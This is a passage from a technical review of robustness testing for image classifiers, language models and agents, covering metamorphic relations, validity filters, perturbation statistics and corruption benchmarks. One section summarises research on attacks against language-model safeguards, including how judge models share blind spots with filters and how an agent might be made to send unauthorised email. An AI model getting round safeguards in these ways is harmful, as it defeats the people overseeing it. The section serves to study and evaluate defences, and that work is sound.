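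They acknowledge that three participants is a small sample and that other datasets may have a different share of invalid images. The human results also come from attacks aimed at a neural network, and people might do worse on attacks designed to fool people. The problem may also affect training, since one picture of a horse could pass for a dog after the weaker attack used there.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives later, informal evidence. It describes a lecture at which the audience saw two attacked images and a short list of classes, and chose the same wrong labels as the model. The note questions the assumption that an 8/255 change never alters what people see. However, the demonstration used only two images and a short list of answers, so it cannot establish how often such changes affect people's perception.

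### Screening a metamorphic relation

An invalid relation can produce false alarms on every input. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a checklist for relations used to test neural networks that approximate slow physical simulations. A relation needs a basis in physics or in the software's design, and the change to the input must meet the relation's stated preconditions. The boundaries of the simulated region and the outputs must still correspond after the change, and the tolerance must be larger than the numerical error of the measurement. The tester then keeps the relation, keeps it only as a stress test, rejects it or defers it until there is more evidence.

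Each run of an accepted relation can end in one of six verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pass | The relation holds within the tolerance |
| Fail | The relation applies, and the outputs violate it |
| Skip | A precondition is missing |
| Out of relation domain | The change produced a case that the relation does not cover |
| Numerical-tolerance issue | Limited numerical precision could explain the result |
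| Inconclusive | The run did not produce enough evidence |

One of Li and colleagues' relations concerns a network that predicts how fluid flows past a cylinder in a channel. Mirroring the channel from top to bottom should mirror the predicted flow. In the real test data, the cylinder is 7.2 mm off centre and the grid is not symmetric, so they decided that the exact relation did not apply. They then built a symmetric channel without a cylinder, where the relation did apply. The network failed, with a relative error of 1.10 against a tolerance of one millionth. This result confirms that the network has not learned the symmetry, but it does not measure the network's error in normal use, where the channel contains a cylinder.

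The same relation can be valid for one system and false for another. In a fluid of constant density, the flow into any small region must equal the flow out. Li and colleagues rejected this relation for air flowing past a wing, where the density varied by a factor of about 2.25. They deferred it for flow past a cylinder because even the reference simulation appeared to violate it on the coarse grid they used.

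Three language models proposed 25 relations without having seen the checklist, and most did not pass it. A panel of other models kept 4, downgraded 2 to stress tests, rejected 13 and deferred 6. In a separate trial, a different panel accepted 7 of 8 candidates, although its members agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict. The rejection rate therefore depends a lot on the candidates and the raters. No human expert judged the relations in either trial.

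### Filtering rewritten sentences

In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) tested small models that classify film reviews, news stories and software issues. A larger language model rewrote the inputs by weakening or removing an influential word or by adding a distracting one. Simpler programs deleted or inserted words. An automatic filter then checked each rewritten text x′ against the original x.

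The filter uses a model trained to judge entailment, whether one text follows from another, and takes the lower of the probabilities for the two directions:

$$M=\min\big(P(x\Rightarrow x'),\,P(x'\Rightarrow x)\big)$$

The filter must check entailment in both directions because "the acting was superb but the plot was weak" entails "the plot was weak", but not the reverse. Checking only the first direction would allow half the review to be deleted. The filter requires M to exceed 0.08. To exclude text that reads much less naturally than the original, it also rejects changes that raise perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to a language model, by more than about 35%.

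Deleting influential words from film reviews changed DistilBERT's answer in 17.57% of cases before filtering and 1.71% after. Chen and Besenk conclude that many of the apparent failures came from invalid rewrites. The drop probably overstates how many, because the filter also discards valid tests.

They recruited people online to judge 383 pairs of original and rewritten texts. For the entailment check, these judges agreed that the label had survived in 179 of the 189 accepted rewrites (94.7%) and in 66 of the 108 rejected ones. (The paper's table appears to swap its headings for false positives and false negatives, but its results for the separate rewriting methods support this reading.) Across both groups, 82% of the rewrites kept their label, so the check reduced the share of invalid tests from 18% to 5% but threw away more valid tests than invalid ones.

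The filter's overall rejection rate ranged from 19% to 69%, depending on how the rewrites were made:

| Method | Accepted by the filter | Label preserved and fluent, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Language model weakens or removes a word | 80.6% | 74.1% |
| Language model adds a distracting word | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Program adds a word at the start | 47.8% | 23.9% |
| Program deletes a word | 37.5% | 19.3% |
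| Program inserts a word at random | 31.4% | 8.6% |

In one of the paper's own examples, the rewrite changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". This passes the checks, with acceptable fluency and an entailment score of 0.65, far above the threshold. But most readers would no longer call the sentence positive, so a model would be right to change its answer.

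### Comparing the remedies

Human review is the most direct check, but it takes a lot of work. Each participant in Bartoldson and colleagues' study labelled 5,258 images. A random sample is often enough. In that study, checking 200 of the 2,629 failures would have been enough to estimate the share of invalid images to within about 6 percentage points.

A smaller budget produces fewer invalid inputs. Reducing the MNIST budget from 0.4 to 0.3 lowered the share of relabelled handmade digits from 88% to 26%. But a smaller budget also excludes harmless changes that the model should handle, and the right size differs from image to image. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, a change that replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple has the same L2 size as random noise that leaves the bird visible.

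A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Such a measure would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. A program could then classify any image correctly by comparing it with one labelled example per class and choosing the class of the nearest one.

Experts who write the relations can rule out invalid changes before a test begins, and a single valid relation can cover thousands of inputs, but the relations still need checking. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* cites a study that found that many published code rewrites unintentionally changed what the program did. It also describes a system for testing nuclear safety software that combines relations from a language model with trial runs and expert feedback.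 The system found all 44 relations that experts had identified and 24 more.

Automatic filters are the practical way to check large numbers of rewritten sentences, since each rewrite can introduce a different error. A strict filter suits a tester who wants few false alarms, but it is less suitable for estimating how often a model fails, because it may remove real failures along with the invalid tests.

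### Filters that share the model's errors

A filter is especially risky if it makes the same mistakes as the model under test. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 validly perturbed images, and the tester keeps only the images that a second model still labels correctly. If the second model errs on 5% of images, independently of the first, it removes about 5 of the 100 errors. If it shares the first model's weaknesses and errs on 60 of those 100 images, the measured failure rate falls from 10% to about 4%.

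The filter can also accept invalid inputs when both models make the same error. If both still classify an altered digit as a 3 when people see a 5, the filter accepts the image and the tester counts the wrong answer as correct.

The tested model's own confidence can't confirm that the correct answer has survived the change. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes large, visible changes designed to make a model keep its original answer after the image has become hard to recognise. On CIFAR-10, the attacked model remained 100% accurate, while a separate recognition model's accuracy fell to about 49%. Five people in a pilot study also did worse than the attacked model.

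Even adversarially trained models can disagree widely with the people they would replace. For *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers gave conflicting labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other robust models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50% agreement. These rates don't apply to ordinary perturbed photographs because the researchers designed the images to cause disagreement, but a filter matters most on images whose label is in doubt.

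Chen and Besenk acknowledge that their method could have correlated biases, because language models both write and check the rewrites. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* recommends using different model families to generate tests, run them and judge the results. This reduces the risk, but models from different families may still share errors learned from similar training data. To measure how much a filter distorts the results, testers can have people label random samples of both accepted and rejected inputs.

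## Testing language models and agents

A language model can word a correct answer in many ways. An agent, a language model that also calls tools such as a booking system, can complete a task by several routes. Testers therefore often have no single correct output to check against. The size of a change to the input is also hard to define. Deleting "not" from an instruction removes three letters but reverses the meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. No norm like those used to measure pixel changes distinguishes the two cases.

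Answers also vary between identical runs. A language model usually picks each word, or part of a word, at random, weighted by probability. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes the model always pick the most probable option, but some variation can remain, according to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, attribute this variation to rounding errors that depend on the order of the calculations and to changes in how many other requests the server processes at the same time.

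### Separating the change from chance

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 questions, repeats them unchanged, and then asks a paraphrase of each. If 6% of the answers change on the repeat and 10% change with the paraphrase, only the extra 4 percentage points can be attributed to the paraphrase. Treating the two rates as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.0 ± 2.4 points. With 200 questions, the margin would be 5.3 points, so chance could explain the whole difference.

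Both rates come from the same questions, so a paired comparison, like the one for two models tested on the same images, can narrow the interval. If the answers to 40 questions changed both times, 20 only on the repeat and 60 only with the paraphrase, the rate for the paraphrase is higher by 4.0 ± 1.7 percentage points. The repeat must hold everything else constant. For example, *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), which measures how much models vary when they analyse customer feedback, fixes the prompt, the documents, the provider's settings and the surrounding software.

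Simple subtraction can still mislead. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the original question 60% of the time and "no" otherwise, but always answers "yes" to the paraphrase. Two runs of the original disagree 48% of the time, while a run of the original and a run of the paraphrase disagree only 40% of the time. The excess is −8 points, even though the paraphrase clearly changed the model's behaviour. The remedy is to repeat the paraphrase as well and subtract the average of the two repeat rates:

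$$D(x,x')-\tfrac12\big[D(x,x)+D(x',x')\big]=\tfrac12\sum_a(p_a-q_a)^2$$

Here D is the probability that two independent runs give different answers, p_a is the probability of answer a to the original x, and q_a is the probability of answer a to the paraphrase x′. The result is zero only if p_a = q_a for every answer a. In the example it is 40 − ½(48 + 0) = 16 points.

Two long answers are rarely identical, so Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use similarity instead of equality:

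1. Collect k answers to the original prompt and k to the changed one.
2. Turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute the similarity between pairs of embeddings.
3. Compare the similarities among the original answers with those between original and changed answers. The effect size is a divergence that equals zero when the two distributions match.
4. Shuffle the 2k answers between the two groups many times and recompute the divergence. If few shuffles give a value as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

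The shuffling needs no further model calls. However, the method never compares the changed answers with one another, so it can miss the same kind of difference as simple subtraction. If the original answers are half "yes" and half "no" and the changed ones are all "yes", about half the pairs match in both distributions, and the test detects no difference.

Rauba and colleagues tested the method by adding instructions to act in various roles to a healthcare question. For GPT-4, the four medical roles gave effect sizes from 0.20 to 0.25, none statistically significant, while the comedian role gave a significant effect size of 0.32. Small samples produce some divergence by chance, so an effect size of 0.2 is hard to interpret without the significance test.

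They also checked whether models react when they should. A patient's name should not affect a recommendation about heart disease, but a change in cholesterol that moves the patient into another risk group should. Which model was best depended on how many false positives a user would accept. Phi-3 detected the most real changes at a false-positive rate of 1%, and Mistral-7B detected the most at 5%.

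Running each prompt more times makes a benchmark score more precise only up to a point, as with repeated noise draws on the same photographs. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) splits the score's variance into variation within prompts and variation between prompts, and repeated runs reduce only the first.

### Ways to change a prompt

| Perturbation | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | "flight" becomes "flihgt" | Too many errors make the text unreadable |
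| Paraphrase | "cancel my subscription" becomes "end my plan" | The new wording asks for something slightly different |
| Reordering | The conditions for a booking come in another order | The order may be part of the instruction |
| Irrelevant text | The user mentions an unrelated trip | The agent may reasonably treat it as relevant |
| Changed format | "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM" | A reformatted date such as 03/04 is ambiguous |

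Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five variations of each task. In their main tests, the variations imitate hurried users, with abbreviations, sentence fragments and typing errors. Two of their examples also change the task itself. In one, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The variation names France and Paris, which makes the task easier because the model no longer has to work out the country or the city. In the other, a customer who would like to leave after 11 AM becomes one who refuses to leave any earlier. Checking that variations keep the original meaning is therefore as necessary here as in tests of text classifiers.

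### Comparing the answers

Exact matching works when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, but it marks a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it in an unexpected way. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. With rigid matching rules, the ranking of the four open-source models varied a lot between templates, with a rank correlation of 0.31. When another language model judged the answers, the correlation rose to 0.92. The paper concludes that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. Four models are few for a rank correlation, but the judging model also agreed closely with human annotators.

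Similarity scores allow for different wordings, but they can miss a small difference that matters. For example, "Take the tablets with food" and "Do not take the tablets with food" share nearly all their words. Rauba and colleagues found that scores that count shared words are also highly sensitive to small changes in wording, and less reliable than embeddings. Embedding scores are better suited to finding broad shifts in meaning than to checking a single fact.

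A judging model can check for the specific fact, but its verdict may depend on how the tester words the request. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges the same ten questions under two equivalent sets of instructions, with 20 trials each. The majority verdict was the same under both sets on eight questions for GPT-4o-mini and on seven for GPT-4.1-mini. With only ten questions, the true agreement rate for GPT-4o-mini could be from about 44% to 97%. Testers may mistake the judge's errors for those of the model being tested unless they measure how much the judge's verdicts vary when the same request is repeated and have people check a sample of them.

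### Searching for useful relations

Every changed prompt needs another model call, and a tester could try a practically unlimited number of changes. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025) starts with 240 metamorphic relations built from 42 ways of altering text. Combining up to four relations gives about 137 million possibilities, ignoring order. The paper aims to find a small group of relations that reveals many failures while using few tokens, the word fragments that providers count when they charge for a model.

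They score each relation by multiplying its failure rate, the share of inputs on which the model's answer violates the relation, by the similarity between the original and altered text. A relation therefore gets little credit for causing failures by making the text unreadable. In their example, a relation with a failure rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29, while one with 0.68 and 0.11 scores only 0.07.

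The search uses genetic algorithms, which improve a population of candidates over many rounds:

1. Create 100 random groups, each with 3 to 30 relations.
2. Try each group on 50 texts drawn from a pool of 600 product reviews and news articles, and record its failure score and token use.
3. Keep the better groups, exchange parts between them, and randomly add, remove or replace some relations.
4. Repeat until the scores stop improving or the search reaches its limit.

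Hyun and colleagues compared four such algorithms with random search on sentiment analysis and summarisation, using Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. They ran each search 30 times. All four beat random search on both tasks with both models. MOEA/D achieved the best combination of failures and cost, but a run on sentiment analysis took 13 to 19 hours, against 4 to 6 hours for the others. A simpler algorithm that adds the two goals into one score came close, so it is the more practical choice for most testers.

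Three alterations, which the paper calls "silver bullets", kept appearing in the best groups: replacing letters with similar-looking digits ("m33t" for "meet"), adding a random word and substituting a synonym. They are reasonable to try first, but adding a random word can change the correct answer, even when the similarity score is high.

Another problem is that the model's answer to the same text can vary between runs. To save money, the program stores the model's answer for each pair of relation and text and reuses it. If an answer changed by chance, the program counts it as a failure each time, so a search for high failure rates tends to favour relations with many chance failures. A tester can correct for this by running the selected groups of relations again on new texts, along with repeated runs of the unchanged texts. Each search also used about 3.5 million tokens, so the method saves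 money only if the tester reuses the selected relations many times.

### Checking what an agent did

When a task leaves a checkable result, a test can compare results instead of text. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) compares the final state of a simulated system. In one task, the agent must book Bob the cheapest flight from London to Paris. The database contains one flight at 500 and another at 300, and the agent succeeds if Bob has a confirmed seat on the cheaper one. The metamorphic relation is that rewording the request should not change whether the agent succeeds, regardless of what it writes or does along the way.

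The benchmark also makes tools fail. At the tested setting, it interferes with about 17.5% of tool calls by returning a timeout, a rate-limit error, incomplete or outdated data, or data in an unexpected format. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran both as a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and as a Reflexion agent, which also reviews its own failures.

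In the main experiment, each model made 480 attempts, including 160 with the original wording and 160 with the strongest rewording, which combined paraphrases, distracting details and corrections partway through a request. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.88% with the original wording to 88.12% with the strongest rewording, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.00% to 88.75%. Gemini's drop of 8.8 points represents 14 extra failures. The margin of error on that drop is 5.7 points if the attempts are treated as independent, but they repeat the same 20 tasks eight times each, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

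Many of the finer comparisons depend on very few attempts. In a separate test of fault types, with 80 attempts each, agents succeeded 79 times with timeouts, 78 with partial responses, 77 with mixed faults and 75 with request limits. Gupta concludes that request limits do the most damage, but the best and worst results differ by only four successes. Under the strongest rewording, ReAct succeeded 72 times and Reflexion 69. ReAct recovered from 81% of 47 faults and Reflexion from 67% of 52, a difference that could also be due to chance.

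Gupta also measures pass^k, how often an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task succeeds twice in a row 64% of the time, while one that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^2 of 80%. Both have the same single-run success rate, but the second is much easier to use safely because a user can learn which tasks not to give it.

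*ReliabilityBench* claims that single-run scores overestimate reliability by 20–40%, but its own results don't support this. The largest drop it reports in success rate between one run and two is from 87.5% to 75.0%, which is an overestimate of 17%. These figures are also puzzling, because five tasks per domain with two runs at each level of rewording can't produce a rate of 87.5%. The paper's test design is therefore more useful than its measurements of these two models.

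An agent may also misbehave and still pass a check of the final state. The flight check tests only whether Bob has a seat on the cheaper flight, so an agent that also booked him on the expensive one would pass. Comparing the whole database with the expected one would catch that mistake, but not an agent that read another customer's records without changing them. For this reason, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the agent's entire sequence of actions.

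### Agents built on 2026 models

More recently, Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on two benchmarks. The agents were based on 15 models, including four released in 2026: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web searches, calculations or work with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service at an airline. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

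They ran each task five times and also measured accuracy under rewording, tool faults and changes in data format. Their robustness score is

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under the change}}{\text{ordinary accuracy}},\,1\right)$$

Most models scored close to 1 under tool faults and changed formats, but their scores under rewording varied much more. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when the customer's wording changed, while several models lost considerably more on GAIA. The newest models were generally somewhat better, but some sensitivity remained.

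The high scores under tool faults are weaker evidence than they look. The program was set to trigger a fault on 20% of calls, but the published pseudocode retries each failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the experiments used this code, the agent encountered a fault on about 2% of its calls, and an agent that made ten calls had a 19% chance of encountering any. Gupta's program passes the error straight to the agent, which is a harder test.

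Rabanser and colleagues attribute the larger losses on GAIA to its open-ended tasks, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead to a different chain of web searches. This is plausible, but the scoring may also contribute. GAIA requires an almost exact match with a short answer, while τ-bench checks the final database. If an agent words its answer more casually when the question is casual, exact matching will exaggerate the loss, as it did in *Flaw or Artifact?*.

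The cap at 1 has a smaller effect in the same direction. Suppose a change has no real effect on an agent that is 60% accurate, and by chance its measured accuracy is 57% in one test and 63% in another. The ratios are 0.95 and 1.05, which average to 1. With the cap, the second ratio becomes 1 and the average falls to 0.975. A score slightly below 1 therefore does not by itself show that a change did harm.

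Variation between identical runs was a more general weakness, even with the temperature set to zero wherever the model allowed it. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails on each task, while a task with four successes in five runs scores only 0.36. All the models had low consistency, and smaller ones often matched or exceeded larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more in which one they use.

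### Are adversarial problems harder for language models?

Unlike paraphrases and tool faults, attacks on a model's safeguards are deliberate. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on these attacks has made no real progress. They say adversarial problems are less clearly defined for language models than for image classifiers, and harder to solve and evaluate.

They argue that success is harder to define for attacks on safeguards than for attacks on image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it causes a wrong label within a fixed perturbation budget, whereas an attack on safeguards succeeds if it produces harmful output, and "harmful" has no formal definition. In image tests, a small budget helps to keep the correct label unchanged. Attacks on safeguards can use any input, because harmful output is unacceptable whatever the input was. Some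 researchers also let the attacker retrain the model.

The problem is harder to solve because text consists of separate symbols, so an attack can't follow a gradient in tiny steps as it can with pixels. Rando and colleagues cite evidence that human experts still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. Developers therefore have no reliable automated way to run a strong adaptive attack. Defences with formal guarantees are also difficult to build when nothing limits the attacker's input.

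Attacks and defences are also hard to evaluate. Many models used to judge answers count anything other than a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless to an attacker. A defence whose filter is similar to the judge may get a nearly perfect score because the judge misses the same harmful cases as the filter. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so testers also have to measure usefulness across an open-ended range of tasks. Companies often update their models without notice, which can prevent anyone from repeating a test on the same system.

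Rando and colleagues themselves set out the best reply, which is that researchers have finally moved from small pixel changes, always a convenient simplification, to the real security problem. Researchers could define equally neat problems for language models, such as letting an attacker alter only a few words, but have mostly chosen to study attackers without such limits. On this view, the work is harder to score because it is more realistic. Rando and colleagues partly agree. They think demonstrating a serious vulnerability is worthwhile even without a precise measure of harm, but want research aimed at scientific understanding to use narrow, formal problems.

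They also consider the objection that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They grant that this may be true of typical attacks, but argue that the worst case has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful output under some attack. Their evidence better supports the claim that progress is hard to measure than the claim that there is none. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the rise in robust accuracy was easy to follow because the attack budget was fixed and the labels were known.

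The success of an attack can be easier to define when the target is an agent. If an attacker wants an agent to send an email without permission, a tester can check whether the agent sent it, without judging how harmful a text is. Rando and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, but such tests take place in simulated environments, and adding new tasks takes a lot of work.

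## When the model has trained on the test's own corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to test models on corruptions they had not seen in training. People cope well with unfamiliar changes to an image, such as a new Instagram filter. But earlier studies had found that training a network on one type of blur did not prepare it for other types, so a good score on a familiar corruption is weak evidence of how a model will handle unfamiliar ones.

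The benchmark's rule against training on its test corruptions leaves two gaps. The distortions it allows can closely resemble the test corruptions. Researchers may also add any other training images, and images from the web already contain blur, noise and compression.

Keeping a few corruptions out of training doesn't test generalization well if they resemble the ones left in. *BIRD* (2025) presents a method for transferring robustness from one model to another. It starts with models trained on ImageNet-C's 15 test corruptions and measures "generalized robustness" on the four extra types, which resemble those 15.

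### Augmentations that resemble the test

Data augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the training images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed how it can prepare a network for a corruption that the test treats as new. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 with one basic type of alteration, overlaying several altered copies of an image, and tested it on motion blur, which none of the networks had trained on. Networks trained on geometric changes, such as shifts, did much better than an ordinary network, while those trained on colour changes did no better. Shifts helped because averaging three copies of an image, shifted by 0, 1 and 2 pixels, gives exactly a simple motion blur three pixels long.

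To measure such similarities, they represent each transformation t by its average effect on a network's internal features:

1. Train a classifier with only standard augmentation, and take the values in its last hidden layer as the features of an image.
2. Apply t to a sample of training images.
3. Subtract the features of each original image from those of its transformed version.
4. Average these differences over the sample.

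In symbols, with f̂ for the features of an image,

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Two transformations are similar if the Euclidean distance between their vectors is small. The minimal sample distance then compares an augmentation method with a corruption:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

Here A is a large sample of the method's augmentations, and the expectation averages over random versions of the corruption. The distance is small if even one sampled augmentation is close to the corruption.

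A small share of training images similar to a test corruption can be enough to keep the error on it low, and comparing averages would miss this. Suppose impulse noise has the vector (10, 0) and motion blur has (0, 10), and a developer trains with impulse noise 10% of the time and motion blur 90% of the time. The average augmentation is (1, 9), which is 12.7 from impulse noise, almost as far as pure motion blur (14.1). The minimal sample distance is close to zero. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on such mixtures, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the training images was almost zero.

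They then trained networks with 512 augmentation schemes, one for every subset of nine basic transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between the minimal sample distance and the error was above 0.6. It reached 0.90 for impulse noise but was 0.27 for brightness and 0.33 for JPEG compression. A scheme with more transformations will usually have a smaller minimal sample distance, so part of the correlation may reflect the variety of the transformations rather than their similarity to the corruption.

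Another experiment is harder to explain that way. The researchers drew 100,000 augmentations from AugMix, a method that combines simple transformations at random, and trained networks on small subsets of them. A network trained on only about 100 of the augmentations closest to the test corruptions did better than one trained with the full method. Choosing the most distant augmentations instead lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

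### ImageNet-C-bar, a set of dissimilar corruptions

If augmentation helps mainly because it resembles the test corruptions, it should help less on corruptions it doesn't resemble. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and used their feature space to select the 10 least like ImageNet-C. The resulting test set, ImageNet-C-bar, includes checkerboards of blocked-out squares, sparkles, concentric waves and distortion like that seen through rippling water.

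The most distant corruptions would probably also be the hardest, so the researchers considered only combinations on which an ordinary network's average error was within 1 percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C. They also fixed the selection procedure before looking at any results for the augmentation methods.

| Training method | Change to the training images | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Difference (points) |
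|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard augmentation only | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 |
| AutoAugment | Learned combinations of edits | 55.0 | 55.7 | +0.7 |
| AugMix | Random mixtures of simple edits | 49.2 | 52.4 | +3.2 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Different artistic styles | 52.4 | 55.8 | +3.4 |
| DeepAugment | Edits to a network's representation of the image | 46.6 | 51.0 | +4.4 |
| ANT | Noise learned to be difficult | 48.8 | 53.9 | +5.1 |
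| Patch Gaussian | Gaussian noise in square patches | 49.3 | 56.6 | +7.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | Both | 41.0 | 48.3 | +7.3 |

On ImageNet-C, AugMix and Patch Gaussian have almost the same advantage over ordinary training, at 8.9 and 8.8 points. On the new set, AugMix's advantage falls to 5.3 points and Patch Gaussian's to 1.1. The rise in error between the two sets can be misleading on its own, though, because DeepAugment with AugMix has the same rise as Patch Gaussian but still has the lowest error on the new set.

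Five other robust models, which don't rely mainly on augmentation, showed no such pattern. Their errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points, so it's unlikely that ImageNet-C-bar is simply harder.

The size of the benefit still depends on which new corruptions the test contains. Every augmentation method helped a lot with the corruption called blue noise sample, which Mintun and colleagues concede is conceptually similar to impulse noise. Without that corruption and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training. AugMix keeps a small advantage, at 54.3%.

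Augmentation can also increase a model's error on an unfamiliar corruption. In the CIFAR-10 version of the new set, Patch Gaussian reduced the error on blue noise sample from 42.9% to 9.0%, but raised the error on chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes that a lens can produce, from 42.9% to 59.5%.

Mintun and colleagues compare the augmentations to a training set and the corruptions to a test set. On this view, ImageNet-C has only 15 test examples, and researchers who repeatedly adjust their methods to it can easily overfit. Mintun and colleagues recommend using one group of corruptions for development and a dissimilar group for the final test. They don't expect ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions to work for this.

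### Web-scale training data and LAION-C

A researcher can list the augmentations used in training, but nobody can inspect every image in a dataset collected from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests models trained on such data with unfamiliar corruptions. They named their benchmark after LAION, a family of public web datasets with hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images.

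They designed six artificial distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web. Each has five levels.

| Distortion | What it does | Level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other photographs of similar colour | tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Moves regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 to 20 regions |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short coloured lines | 224 to 60 columns |
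| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with circles, squares and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes in small pieces of other photographs | 100 to 1,200 pieces |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | brightness shifts of 50 to as much as 255 |

(The paper's text gives the mosaic numbers as tiles per side, but its table labels them tile sizes, which fits the results better.)

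To make human testing practical, they grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair. The test uses 273 photographs per broad class, each with six distortions at five levels, for a total of 131,040 images. They ran 58 vision models on it and also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of 48,000 images.

### Is LAION-C new to these models?

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. First, they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar images. This shows that models could have seen such corruptions in training, but not how often. It also doesn't show that LAION-C's distortions are absent from LAION. Photo mosaics and glitch art are established styles, and a public program for making glitch images inspired LAION-C's glitch distortion. A fair comparison would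 require searching for both sets of distortions.

The second kind of evidence is difficulty. On a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, the better models' scores level off, while their scores on LAION-C are lower and more spread out. But a test can be difficult even if its corruptions aren't new to the model. Stickers at the highest level hide about 92% of the object, which would be a problem even for a model that had trained on stickers. Li and colleagues also built in some of the difficulty by setting the highest levels so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the difficulty of their two test sets.

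For the third kind, they calculated the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of two sets of images:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together. Using features from a CLIP model, they found a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

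This is the most direct of the three comparisons, but it describes whole datasets, so it barely reflects rare images. If one web image in 10,000 were a mosaic, a dataset of 400 million images would contain 40,000 mosaics, but they would barely affect the average features. Mintun and colleagues' experiments with impulse noise suggest that a small share of similar examples can matter a great deal. There is also no threshold distance above which a distortion counts as new.

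A fine-tuning experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that the LAION-C distortions were unfamiliar to the model, although Li and colleagues ran it to check that LAION-C is solvable. They fine-tuned a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 images with these distortions. Its accuracy on images with the strongest vertical-line distortion rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so the images must have contained enough information that the model had not learned to use. Accuracy on images with the strongest sticker distortion was still only 14.3% after training, so most of the difficulty there comes from what the stickers hide. Repeating the experiment with ImageNet-C would show whether training on its corruptions brings a smaller gain, as it should if models have already trained on them.

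### How people compare with the models

Li and colleagues also tested 19 students in a darkened laboratory. Each student saw 600 distorted images, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image and 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. The table gives average accuracy over the five levels, where guessing would score about 6%. EVA-G and EVA02-L are large vision transformers.

| Accuracy (%) | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Geometric shapes | Stickers | Luminance | Mean |
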